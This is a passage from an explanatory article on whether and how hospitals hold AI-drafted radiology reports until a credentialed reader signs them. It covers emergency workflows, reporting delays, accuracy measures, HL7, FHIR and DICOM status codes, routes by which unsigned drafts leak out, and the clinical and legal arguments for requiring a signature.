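# Radiologist sign-off for AI-drafted radiology reports

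## How a scan is read, reported and acted on

A radiology report is the formal written account of what a medical scan shows. A qualified person writes it, the clinician who asked for the scan uses it to decide on treatment, and it stays in the patient's record. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft the report directly from the images. Most hospitals that use these systems keep the draft from treating clinicians and patients until a credentialed reader has approved it. The credentialed reader is a radiologist or, in some countries, a specially trained radiographer. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which the reader takes responsibility for the text. A hold until sign-off is the system setting that keeps the draft from everyone else until then.

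Whether holding a draft report for radiologist sign-off protects patients depends on what happens while the draft waits. In emergency departments, clinicians often treat patients and send them home before any formal report exists.

### One patient, from order to recall

Suppose a woman slips on ice on a Saturday evening and arrives at an English emergency department with a swollen wrist. A nurse practitioner examines her and orders an X-ray. The order goes to the radiology information system (RIS), which manages imaging orders and reports. Someone in radiology must then agree that the X-ray is worth the radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists notes in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025) that UK law reserves this decision for humans. A radiographer takes the X-ray and sends the images to the PACS, the system that stores and displays them. The X-ray then joins a list of scans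 waiting for a report.

The nurse practitioner opens the images herself without waiting for that list, looks for a break and decides what to do. The Royal College of Radiologists treats this as a parallel process to radiology's own. Resident doctors or nurse practitioners often take this first look, and senior oversight is patchy outside normal hours, according to the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection software, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

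Where no immediate report is available, the Society of Radiographers' *Radiographer Preliminary Clinical Evaluation* (2024) recommends that the radiographer write the referrer a short comment on what the images appear to show. Under an older custom, the "red dot", the radiographer flags any image that looks abnormal without adding a comment. The society now considers the dot ambiguous, partly because one dot can mask a second abnormality.

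Say the nurse practitioner sees no fracture and the woman goes home with painkillers. On Tuesday a credentialed reader opens the X-ray, finds a crack near the end of the radius and signs the final report. The report goes back to the emergency department, where a clinician compares it with what the department did on Saturday and telephones the patient. Calling her back because a later reading changed the diagnosis is a recall. Saturday's decision was a false-negative discharge: the hospital sent her home although her images showed a significant abnormality that the clinician had missed. The days in between can matter. Clinical experts told the committee behind NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) that a two-week delay in treating a wrist fracture may let new bone form, so that the patient then needs a different kind of surgery. (NICE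 is the body that issues guidance to the health service in England.)

A correct final report doesn't guarantee that the patient is recalled. France and Smith (2025), in *Management of Investigation Results in the Emergency Department*, describe reports that go to the place where the patient was scanned instead of to the consultant who requested the scan. They want departments to review time-critical results in real time and the rest within 72 hours. The reader also often can't tell whether anyone already knows about a finding. *Interdepartmental Communication in Emergency Radiology*, from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes one hospital where the emergency clinician can attach a note to the X-ray in the PACS. A reader who finds a fracture can then see whether the clinician found it too, and flags it if there is no note.

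The sequence changes if the woman has hit her head and needs a CT scan. A trainee radiologist may well write a preliminary report that night, which the emergency team can see and act on, and a senior radiologist reviews it later. In the United States, under the American College of Radiology's guidance, a radiologist off site can write the preliminary report and a local colleague can finalise it afterwards. Quality-improvement material from the RSNA, the North American radiology society, defines a change between the two readings as significant if the care team had access to the preliminary one and the difference may alter the patient's work-up or management. By this definition, correcting an AI draft can be a significant change only if people outside radiology could open the draft before it was finalised.

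Readers may add an addendum to a final report after the patient is discharged, often when a consultant looks at the scan again. France and Smith list small brain bleeds, neck fractures and lung tumours among the findings reported this way.

### Who may report, and why the report comes late

In the UK, radiologists, who are doctors, and reporting radiographers produce most formal reports. Reporting radiographers have taken postgraduate training and passed examinations that qualify them to give a definitive report, usually within a limited field such as limb X-rays. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) also recognise some other doctors as reporters, for example cardiologists who report heart scans.

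Some X-rays never get a radiology report. A hospital can delegate the reading to the referrer, such as an orthopaedic surgeon, who meets the UK radiation regulations by writing an interpretation in the patient's notes. The radiology information system may then issue a standard automated report, which is a stock line of text not generated by AI. In the US, the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Interpretation of imaging diagnostic tests* also accepts that emergency clinicians may interpret images at the time of care, within the limits of their training.

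UK rules require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, and clinical experts advising NICE took this to rule out using fracture software on its own. The rules don't require that person to be a radiologist, or a radiologist to sign off before treatment. Hospitals that hold AI drafts until sign-off therefore apply a stricter check to them than to a nurse practitioner's own opinion, which takes effect immediately.

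NICE's fracture guideline asks for the definitive written report of an emergency X-ray before the patient leaves the department, so the Saturday patient should not have gone home without one. People in the field call this hot reporting, and a report that arrives after the patient has left is a cold report. In practice, hot reporting tends to be limited to office hours. At Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, radiographers report mostly limb X-rays in real time from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and X-rays taken at other times go into "catch-up" reporting. Such schemes often exclude chest X-rays. France and Smith say an X-ray report can take anywhere from 10 minutes to 10 days.

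The reason is mostly staffing. Novak and colleagues consider round-the-clock hot reporting unfeasible in the NHS because there are too few specialist reporters. The official targets are also looser than the fracture guideline. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) allows up to 12 hours for an emergency X-ray, ideally under 4 in normal working hours, and a trainee's provisional report counts. A department can therefore meet the 12-hour limit every time and still send most of its evening patients home before their X-rays are reported.

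In March 2026, radiology departments in England reported 39% of X-rays and 60% of CT scans on the day of the test, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). For chest X-rays the share was 28%. These percentages combine emergency patients with those referred by family doctors, so they probably understate how quickly emergency imaging is reported. The dataset also counts in whole days, so it can't be used to check a 12-hour limit.

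A late report can do harm even when the patient stays in hospital. HSSIB, which investigates patient-safety incidents in England, examined the case of a 76-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with chest pain and had a chest X-ray. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack, put a stent in a blood vessel in her heart and sent her home. The X-ray report, completed 12 days after the test, identified a possible lung cancer.

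An emergency CT usually has a report while the patient is still in the building, so holding the AI draft for sign-off delays it by minutes or hours. For a wrist X-ray taken on a Saturday night, the hold lasts until after the patient has left, so the draft can influence the discharge only if somebody releases it before sign-off or a credentialed reader becomes available much sooner than now.

### Flags, marks and drafts

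AI can enter this sequence at several points. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews worklist prioritisation, image analysis and report generation as separate stages. Their outputs could lead a clinician to take different actions.

Triage software moves a scan up the reading queue when it detects signs of something urgent, but it does not issue a diagnosis. Its main effect is that the credentialed reader opens the scan sooner. An emergency clinician who can see the flag might call the radiologist or keep the patient in the department a little longer, but the flag alone doesn't show her where to look. The danger is that unflagged scans wait longer as others overtake them, and that a clinician might wrongly take a missing flag for an all-clear.

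A mark on the image is more specific. The software draws a box or heat map over the suspicious spot, and the PACS typically shows the result as an extra, labelled image beside the originals. In the trial that Novak and colleagues describe, emergency staff see boxes around suspected fractures in their ordinary viewer and may use them as advice. A clinician who sees a box will presumably look at that spot again, and may then splint the wrist, refer the patient to a fracture clinic or order a CT scan. If no box appears, the clinician may discharge the patient too confidently. Experts advising NICE worried about this over-reliance, and that staff using fracture software might look less carefully for other problems.

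A full AI draft differs from boxes on an image because clinicians already act on written reports. It can describe the whole image, including what the software found to be normal, offer a diagnosis and recommend follow-up. A clinician could discharge, admit or refer a patient without opening the images, and could copy the text into the notes. A draft can also include the explicit claim "no fracture", which a missing box only leaves readers to infer. A hospital might reasonably hold drafts until sign-off while showing the boxes to everyone, and people arguing about "releasing AI findings" can quickly misunderstand each other if one side means boxes and the other means reports.

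### Counting the misses

Arguments about any of these outputs rely on a few measures of accuracy, which are easiest to define with a worked example. Novak and colleagues expect about 3,000 X-rays a month for possible fracture at each hospital trust in their trial, of which about 800 will show a fracture. Suppose the people reading them have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 87%, which are NICE's figures for readers without AI help.

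| | Fracture present | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports a fracture | 592 | 286 | 878 |
| Reader reports no fracture | 208 | 1,914 | 2,122 |
| Total | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the reader finds, here 592 of 800. Specificity is the share of fracture-free X-rays that the reader correctly clears, here 1,914 of 2,200. Negative predictive value is the share of X-rays called clear by the reader that are actually fracture-free, here 1,914 of 2,122, or about 90%.

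Not all of the 208 misses would lead to false-negative discharges. Some of those patients will be in hospital for another reason, and a careful clinician may splint a wrist that looks broken even if the X-ray seems normal. The figure of 208 is also probably too high. Experts told NICE that unaided readers in the studies did worse than they would expect in practice, and study readers typically see the X-ray without the patient or the notes. In the study that supplied the 74%, AI help raised sensitivity to 83%. With specificity unchanged, that would cut the misses in the table from 208 to 136.

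Negative predictive value depends on the share of patients who are ill. If only 5% of the 3,000 X-rays showed a fracture, the same reader would score above 98% with no more skill. Software that called every X-ray normal would score 95% and miss every fracture. A high negative predictive value therefore means little without the sensitivity beside it, especially for software meant to clear normal scans.

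Novak and colleagues use the final report as the standard for whether a fracture was present, but the people who write those reports can see the AI's boxes. If the software and the reader miss the same fracture, the study counts that as a correct negative.

### What "non-actionable" means

A hospital may describe an unsigned AI draft as "non-actionable". The word covers arrangements that work quite differently on a busy night.

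In the strictest of them, only the credentialed reader can see the draft. The emergency department and the patient cannot open it, so they cannot act on its findings, whether true or false. For the woman with the wrist, the draft has no effect until Tuesday.

Elsewhere the draft is visible but carries a label such as "unverified". But emergency staff already use a similar document, the trainee's preliminary report, which their hospital expects them to act on. They would have to remember that the trainee's report is meant to guide immediate care and that the AI draft, which may carry a very similar label, is not.

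The loosest version of the sign-off requirement lets clinicians see the draft but has a policy against using it. This policy is hard to enforce because an access log can record that a clinician opened the draft, but not whether it changed her mind. A nurse practitioner who has just read "fracture of the distal radius" will look at the wrist again, and it is not clear that anyone would want to stop her.

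### The positions in dispute

There are four competing views on what hospitals should do. The first is that a credentialed reader should sign every report before anyone acts on it, in keeping with the Royal College of Radiologists' standard that a named human author approve all AI-derived content. The second is that emergency clinicians should see AI findings at once, since they already make decisions without a report. The third is that AI should issue the final report on certain normal scans without a human reading them, which is called autonomous reporting. The fourth is that hospitals should keep sign-off but redesign it, because a signature is weak evidence that anyone looked at the images properly.

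## How software withholds an AI draft until a reader signs

A hospital that wants a signature before anyone acts on an AI draft has to coordinate at least four systems: the AI platform, the PACS, the RIS and the electronic patient record. These systems often come from different suppliers and exchange messages in standard formats. The messages carry status labels, but each system also needs local rules for who can see reports with each label, because a label alone does not hide a draft.

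Few UK hospitals need the whole sign-off arrangement yet. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 workforce census, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI but only 11% used it to draft reports, according to Digital Health News' *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR*. That may be why most technical guidance covers marks on images and short lists of findings, and has little on full reports.

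### From the scanner to the patient record

In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the radiographer triggers the AI platform by marking the examination complete on the RIS. The platform, a separately hosted system that can run many algorithms, copies the images from the PACS, analyses them and later deletes its copy. Emergency staff can open the plain images in the meantime. Under the first edition of this guidance, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows* (2021), scans went to the AI platform before the PACS, so emergency staff would have had to wait for the software too.

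The AI's boxes and outlines go to the PACS in DICOM, the standard format for medical images and related files. Findings in words, such as "haemorrhage", go to the PACS as a DICOM structured report and to the RIS as an HL7 message, a format named after the standards body that publishes it. Reporting software can then build the AI draft from these results. *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a profile published by the international initiative IHE, describes report-creation systems that fetch AI results from the PACS and use them to fill in fields of a draft. An IHE profile specifies how to use existing standards together.

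When the analysis is finished, the platform notifies the radiology information system (RIS), which moves the study onto the reading list. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI results to be in the picture archiving and communication system (PACS) before the reader starts. The reader opens the images and the AI draft, edits the text and signs it, and the RIS sends the final report to the patient record. In its reporting standards, the college encourages a pause of up to two minutes between signing and release so the reader can correct typing errors. Once somebody else has opened the report, any change requires a documented new version and a notice to the people who use the report.

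The results take two routes, so the hospital needs a hold on each. Blocking the text in the RIS still leaves a box visible in the PACS, where emergency staff look at their patients' scans.

### The status codes

Most radiology information systems today use the HL7 version 2 message format. A message has one status code for the order, another for the report as a whole and another for each finding. These codes are easy to confuse because the same letter can have different meanings. For example, A means "some, but not all, results available" in the order status but "amended" in the status of a single finding.

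The college's consultation draft relies on the order status. The AI platform sends an A when it finishes, and the RIS then puts the study on the reading list. This fits the HL7 standard poorly. HL7 defines the order codes as reports of where an order stands, "not intended to initiate action", and allows only the system that fulfils the order to issue them. In radiology that is normally the RIS, not an add-on AI platform. The codes are also in the wrong order if taken literally, because the radiographer's code, CM, means that the order is complete, and the A that follows means that some results are still missing. This can work if both suppliers agree to it, but a hospital can't assume that a RIS will move a study just because an A arrives.

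An A also doesn't show whether a person has checked the result. HL7 records that in the result status, where R means "results stored; not yet verified", P means a verified early result with the final one still to come, and F means a result that is stored and verified. An unsigned AI draft is therefore an R. Staff are likely to send it as a P by mistake, since hospitals use "preliminary" loosely for anything that isn't final. A P means someone has verified the text, so the AI draft would appear in the patient record with the same status as a trainee's report.

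FHIR is HL7's newer standard, designed for exchanging data over the web. HL7's official conversion table (2025) pairs the version 2 codes with the FHIR codes shown here, and the last column gives the corresponding DICOM flags.

| Document | HL7 v2 result status | FHIR DiagnosticReport.status | DICOM structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unsigned | R | partial | UNVERIFIED |
| Trainee's preliminary report | P | preliminary | PRELIMINARY (verified only if the hospital authorises trainees to verify) |
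| Signed report | F | final | VERIFIED and FINAL |
| Signed report, later corrected | C | corrected | New VERIFIED and FINAL version with a later time |

Converting R to "partial" loses the information that nobody has verified the result, because HL7 defines a partial report as one whose data "may be incomplete or unverified". "Preliminary" is also a subtype of "partial". If a hospital sets its emergency screens to show partial reports so that doctors can read what trainees write, the AI drafts will appear too. The display rule therefore has to name the exact code. Upgrading FHIR won't solve the problem, because release 4 and the 2026 ballot version of release 6 define partial, preliminary and final the same way.

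HL7 version 2 also has a status code R for single findings, meaning "entered, not verified", but HL7's draft table for converting version 2 to FHIR gives no equivalent. Whoever builds the interface has to choose a FHIR status, and a careless default could turn an unverified "haemorrhage" into a final result.

A rule that displays only "final" reports in the patient record can be too strict. FHIR has separate codes for reports that change after signing (amended, corrected and appended), so the record could miss these reports and the clinician would go on reading the old version. The U code in HL7 Version 2 lets a radiology system make a preliminary result final without sending it again, which is safe only if the reader changed nothing.

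DICOM has the clearest model of sign-off. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) requires every structured report to have a verification flag. UNVERIFIED means "not attested to". A VERIFIED report must be complete and must include the time of verification and the name of the person accountable for its content. A separate flag marks a report as preliminary or final, but it is optional, so a filter that relies on it alone will fail on files that omit it. If several versions exist, the most recently verified version marked FINAL takes precedence.

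The DICOM standard also separates writing, checking and verifying. In one of its examples, a detection device writes a document, a technologist attests to it and a physician then verifies it. The technologist's check is recorded but doesn't release the document. If the signed document reuses content from the AI's document, it must reference that document so an auditor can compare the two.

When a trainee edits an AI draft and issues it as a preliminary report, the status should change from R to P because a doctor has checked the text. Emergency staff may then act on the report, although no credentialed reader has signed it. The hospital has to decide whether its hold ends with the trainee's check or with the final signature, since the codes permit either.

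### What the standards leave to the hospital

IHE's AI Results profile covers how systems store, retrieve and display AI output, but not how it is approved. IHE mentions that a hospital might require someone to approve results before other clinicians can see them, and leaves this to local policy and a separate layer of workflow software. Two products can therefore conform to the profile even if one shows unsigned results to the whole hospital and the other shows them only to radiologists.

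IHE has started to fill part of this gap. At a test event in Trieste in 2024, nine organisations worked on connecting AI to reporting systems. According to IHE-Europe (2025), they saw a need for a standard way to pass on a reader's assessment of an AI finding, both for clinical work and for monitoring the software. This led IHE to publish *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) for trial use in June 2025. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) shows AIRA in a single reporting workflow with three other profiles, which cover running the AI, handling its results and producing the report. Because AIRA is for trial use, hospitals can't count on their suppliers to support it, so they should ask each supplier what its product does with an unverified result.

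### The college's technical provisions

The college published the final second edition of its guidance in October 2026, replacing the 2021 edition, according to the NHS library bulletin Latest Health News' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2026). The provisions described here come from the consultation draft, and the final wording may differ.

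The Royal College of Radiologists prefers AI marks that a viewer can switch on and off, which several DICOM formats allow by storing the marks separately from the image. A secondary capture is a new picture with the marks burned into its pixels. In 2021 the college ruled that secondary capture was "not an acceptable image formatting option". The consultation draft calls it "currently acceptable", although the draft also warns that trainees cannot "unsee" such marks. The change may be because too many products still produce only secondary captures. Accepting them makes it harder to withhold AI marks until a reader signs, because a hospital has fewer ways to hide burned-in marks.

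Each AI result should come with a declaration that lists the abnormalities the software looked for and gives its sensitivity and specificity for each. The list may be more useful than the accuracy figures, because if a head CT product checks only for bleeding, skull fracture and stroke, a blank result is no evidence about a tumour. The college now wants the declaration as coded data within the study and discourages the PDF it recommended in 2021.

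When AI detects an urgent finding such as a brain bleed before anyone has read the scan, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers moving the scan up the reading list. The radiologist who opens it can then decide whether to issue a critical alert, so the emergency team hears about the bleed from someone who has looked at the images. The 2021 edition was less strict. In a short section on emergency doctors, the college said it expected computer-generated reports to help them identify fractures and collapsed lungs. The consultation draft has no such section.

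Moving a scan up the list helps when a radiologist is working through that list. At a hospital with no reader on duty, the scan stays unread even at the top.

### Access, logs, versions and failures

Status codes withhold a draft only if the software also uses access roles to control who can open results with each code. A simple set of rules would let only readers and system administrators open results with status R, let emergency staff open trainees' preliminary reports and anything signed, and limit the patient portal to signed reports. The restriction has to apply only to the AI output, because emergency staff still need the study's images. It fails if people share logins, because a doctor using a workstation where a radiologist is logged in can see everything the radiologist can.

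A hospital can use logs to check whether the rules work. IHE strongly recommends that systems record when and where they distribute and display AI results. From these records, the hospital can list every unsigned result that appeared on a screen outside radiology. The list should be empty, and any entry indicates a route that the hospital needs to close. After an incident, investigators can also use the records to find out what the emergency doctor could have seen at the time.

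*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes a system that links statements in a report to the evidence for them and exports the report only after sign-off. Kazemzadeh and Naderi work for a company, Xylemed, and present a blueprint with no clinical results. Their system would record the source, time, review status and, where relevant, software version of each structured element, and would track the reader's edits. A hospital that keeps only the signed text can't later tell which errors came from the software and which from the reader. IHE notes that some hospitals may choose to delete AI results shortly after reporting, which would have the same effect.

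A software update can change how well the AI performs. The college asks hospitals to monitor for this, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend locking the version and keeping a plan for returning to the old one. An update might also reset a display or routing option and release unsigned drafts without anyone noticing. Hospitals could catch most such faults by sending a dummy patient through the system after every update and checking what appears on an emergency department screen.

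If a study joins the reading list only when the AI platform reports that it has finished, a crash can keep the study off the list. The 2021 edition let radiographers bypass a crashed or delayed platform and send images straight to the PACS. In the newer design the images are already in the PACS, but the consultation draft sets no time limit after which the study joins the list without its AI result. Hospitals should set a limit, perhaps ten minutes for an emergency CT, after which the list should show the study with the words "no AI result". Otherwise a reader may mistake a crash for a scan on which the software found nothing.

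Sometimes the AI result arrives after the reader has signed. IHE accepts this and leaves the coordination to other systems. The college suggests that the radiologist "may want to review the images and amend the report", while taking care not to be swayed by the AI. That seems too weak, because a late result that goes straight to the patient record would be an unsigned finding beside a signed report and might contradict it, while a late result that nobody has to open could go unread. It is safer to keep the result unverified and put the study back on the reading list under a named person. If that person changes the report, the new version goes out as a correction.

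### How unsigned output gets out, and what to do about it

Even a correctly labelled AI draft can reach people by routes that the status rule doesn't govern. Burned-in annotations are probably the easiest to overlook. The PACS stores an annotated copy of a scan as an ordinary image with no verification flag, so any clinician who opens the study can see it. The copy stays there after sign-off, even if the radiologist has rejected the finding. A hospital can prevent this by buying software that stores its marks separately and by tying their display to the user's role. An on-off switch is not enough, since an emergency doctor could turn the marks on. If a supplier can provide only annotated copies (secondary captures), the hospital can send them to a store that only radiology can open. Some hospitals deliberately show the marks to emergency staff, as in the fracture-software trial that Novak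 and colleagues describe.

Some triage software sends phone alerts to a stroke or trauma team through the supplier's own app. These alerts never pass through the radiology information system (RIS), so no status code applies to them. A hospital that wants a strict hold on AI findings can send the alerts only to the on-call radiologist, who looks at the scan and then phones the team. If the alerts go directly to the team, the hospital is releasing AI findings before sign-off and should state this in its written policy.

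When somebody copies text from an AI draft, the copy may not show that the draft is unsigned. A radiology trainee might paste two sentences into the patient's notes or a message to a colleague, and the reader would see ordinary medical prose. To help prevent this, the software can include the words "unsigned AI draft" in the text itself, at the start of each paragraph, and remove them at sign-off. The reporting window can also block copying. Neither measure stops someone from reading the draft aloud over the telephone, so limiting how many people can open it helps most.

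Clinical databases and decision-support systems can also pick up AI results, and IHE expects them to. For example, a prescribing tool that found "haemorrhage" in the PACS could warn an emergency doctor against a blood thinner before anyone had read the scan. Hospitals can prevent this by letting such tools query only verified documents. An interface should stop any message containing a code it can't convert, rather than send it with a guessed code.

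The patient portal needs the most caution because no clinician stands between it and the patient. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients viewed 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor did, so the patient may well be the first to read an AI draft released with the wrong status. The portal should therefore show only reports with the status codes final, amended, corrected or appended, and block all others, including "unknown". If a draft gets through, the hospital can withdraw it with the FHIR code "entered-in-error". HL7 notes in the code's definition that people may already have made decisions based on the report, so someone also has to contact the patient and the clinician.

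### One head CT, minute by minute

Suppose a 71-year-old man falls at home on a weekday evening and has a CT scan of his head. A consultant radiologist is on duty. The hospital uses a strict hold with the rules described above, and its portal releases signed reports at once. The AI platform runs one algorithm for bleeding and another for skull fractures. The second has stalled, so the scan goes ahead without it when the hospital's time limit expires. The times are invented. The status column gives the HL7 version 2 code, then the FHIR code, then the DICOM flags.

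| Time | Event | Status | Emergency team can see | Patient can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Radiographer marks the scan complete; AI platform copies the images | No report yet; registered in FHIR | Plain images | Nothing |
| 21:06 | AI returns a box around a suspected bleed and a draft report; scan moves to the top of the list | R; partial; UNVERIFIED | Plain images | Nothing |
| 21:08 | Radiologist opens the images and the AI draft | Unchanged | Plain images | Nothing |
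| 21:11 | Radiologist confirms the bleed and telephones the emergency doctor | Unchanged | Plain images, plus the radiologist's spoken opinion | Nothing |
| 21:19 | Radiologist edits the draft, adds "no skull fracture" and signs; two-minute pause begins | F; final; VERIFIED and FINAL | Plain images | Nothing |
| 21:21 | RIS releases the report | Unchanged | Signed report | Signed report |
| 21:48 | Second algorithm returns a suspected skull fracture; scan goes back on the reading list | Signed report unchanged; new AI result is R, partial, UNVERIFIED | Signed report | Signed report |
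| 22:03 | Radiologist looks again, agrees, signs a correction and telephones | C; corrected; new VERIFIED and FINAL version | Signed report, plus the radiologist's spoken opinion | Signed report |
| 22:05 | RIS releases the correction | Unchanged | Corrected report | Corrected report |

The hold kept the AI draft from the emergency team for 15 minutes, but the team learned of the bleed after five because the radiologist telephoned before finishing the report. For 42 minutes, the emergency doctor had a signed report that wrongly ruled out the skull fracture. For the last 15 of those minutes, the hospital's systems contained a correct AI finding that the doctor could not see. If the hospital had released AI results immediately, the doctor would have seen a signed report of "no skull fracture" and an unsigned AI box around a fracture. Calling the radiologist would have been the only quick way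 to tell which was right.

All these intervals depend on the radiologist who opened the scan at 21:08. The Saturday wrist X-ray had no such reader until Tuesday.

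## The case for requiring a signature on every report

If an AI draft had identified the woman's wrist fracture on Saturday evening, holding the draft for a radiologist's signature would have kept the finding from the emergency department until Tuesday. Supporters of sign-off accept this delay. They see an imaging report as a medical opinion about one patient, which software can help write but only a trained person can give.

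In its consultation draft on linking AI to reporting systems, the Royal College of Radiologists supports requiring a radiologist to sign every report. It expects radiologists to keep issuing the "human actionable report, personalised to the patient" however much AI their department installs. It also says a radiologist needs to verify the accuracy and context of text from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

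### What the reader adds

The college points out that a human reader considers the patient's symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and tissue samples, any of which can change what a shadow means. A pale patch on a chest X-ray is probably an infection if the patient has a fever, and probably an old scar if an X-ray from five years ago shows the same patch. The reader then recommends a next step, which often depends on what the local hospital can offer.

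The argument that radiologists have context the software lacks was stronger when software worked from the image alone. Harrison.ai's drafting tool also uses earlier images, the patient's clinical history and previous reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Radiologists often have less context than the argument assumes. A nurse practitioner who examines a patient's wrist on Saturday knows where it hurts, but the radiologist who reads the images on Tuesday may have only a request form with the words "fall, painful wrist". The radiologist can still phone the emergency department to ask.

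### Strange errors and shared errors

Emergency clinicians have years of experience with trainees' mistakes. They know that a tired trainee may overlook a faint fracture, and they check accordingly. They are much less familiar with the mistakes of a drafting model, which may overlook the same fracture but may also describe, in equally fluent prose, something that isn't in the image.

Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a Stanford radiologist, has evaluated more than ten of these models. She said they tend to be weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and can still invent them (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). She also found that the models differed widely depending on where their training images came from. Learning to distrust one model's measurements may therefore do little to help a clinician judge another model.

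Drafting software is also harder to test than older software. Testing a product that looks for one abnormality means measuring its sensitivity and specificity for that abnormality. A draft could mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a comparison with an earlier scan. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding separately would be infeasible.

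False alarms add up when software checks each scan for many abnormalities. If it checks for 100, with a specificity of 99% for each, a completely normal scan will produce one false finding on average. If the errors are independent, about 63% of normal scans will have at least one. Raising the specificity to 99.9% lowers this to about 10%, which still leaves a lot of healthy patients with a false finding in their draft report. Somebody has to remove these findings before a clinician orders tests because of them.

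The other worry is that a faulty model can repeat its error wherever it runs, while a careless radiologist harms patients at only one or two hospitals. Aidoc (2026), which makes triage and drafting software, says nearly 2,000 hospitals use its products. If each of them saw one patient a week with a certain kind of brain bleed, and an update lowered the software's sensitivity for it from 90% to 85%, the software would miss about 100 more bleeds a week. Each hospital would have one extra miss about every 20 weeks, and probably nobody there would notice a pattern.

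Sign-off protects these patients only if the reader would have found the bleed without the software's help. If readers mostly accept the drafts, they will sign the same error in 2,000 hospitals. A rise in the number of bleeds that readers add to drafts would point to a fault, but someone has to collect corrections from many hospitals to see it. The college asks departments to monitor for changes in performance, but in this example a single department would miss the fault.

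### Someone who answers for the report

Under the college's draft, radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they use AI. This gives patients someone to ask about a report, and gives a professional regulator someone to investigate if the report was negligent. Supporters also expect radiologists to read a report more carefully if they will have to defend it, though they could be wrong about this.

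Other professional bodies take similar positions. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the RSNA wrote jointly to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they thought it unlikely the agency could assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, in its ethical principles for AI in medicine, places liability for decisions principally on the responsible doctor, but says the hospital that chose the software and the company that made it may share responsibility.

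These statements establish who is responsible for a report under current practice. They don't show that this practice is the safest, and radiologists have an interest in remaining necessary. A legislature could make manufacturers responsible for AI reports instead. For now, an emergency doctor who acts on an unsigned draft is relying on an opinion that no clinician has taken responsibility for.

### What the law requires

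The main rules in the United States, the European Union and the UK require a human interpretation, human oversight or a signed record. None expressly forbids a treating clinician from seeing an AI draft before sign-off. Hospitals that ban this do so under local policy and professional guidance.

US hospitals must meet federal conditions to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. For radiology, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* requires the radiologist or other practitioner to sign "reports of his or her interpretations". Inspectors check that the person who signed is the one who read and evaluated the study. A radiologist who signs an AI draft without looking at the images would therefore break the rule.

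The signer need not be a radiologist, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a radiologist's interpretation only for tests that the hospital's medical staff decide need a radiologist's specialised knowledge. The signature rule sets no deadline and doesn't specify who may see the text beforehand. Under the Code's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's record, which adds a financial reason to produce one.

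The University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023) requires a radiologist to sign every report before it leaves the department, to verify that the report is accurate. The policy first took effect in 1997, long before AI drafted reports.

The FDA's rule for triage software, published in the Federal Register (2020), keeps the ordinary reading process as the default for every scan. The software may notify chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the queue (FindLaw). It also may not pass on any image analysis beyond the triage result. A stroke doctor can therefore receive an alert before a radiologist reads the scan, but software that wrote a paragraph describing the bleed would need a different kind of FDA authorisation.

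FDA clearance for an AI product can be narrow. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung, but its results are not for standalone use in clinical decisions, according to its entry in the Innolitics database of FDA clearances.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, to standards set by the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients about the AI, which is awkward for radiologists because they seldom meet patients. Civil penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and three violations can lead to action against a licence. The American Medical Association notes that many state bills on AI in health care include a duty to inform patients.

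The Texas law comes close to requiring sign-off, but it also does not specify when the review must happen. A radiologist could review Saturday's drafts on Tuesday and still have reviewed all of them. Whether a hospital may show those drafts to emergency staff before then would depend on the board's standards and on who counts as the practitioner using the AI.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but not a radiologist's signature. Article 14 requires companies to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

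These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the starting date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The new date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another delay.

The amended Act could turn out weaker for drafting software than its articles suggest:

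- The European Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 accordingly. Article 14, on oversight by design, is in that range. The hospital's duty in Article 26 is not.
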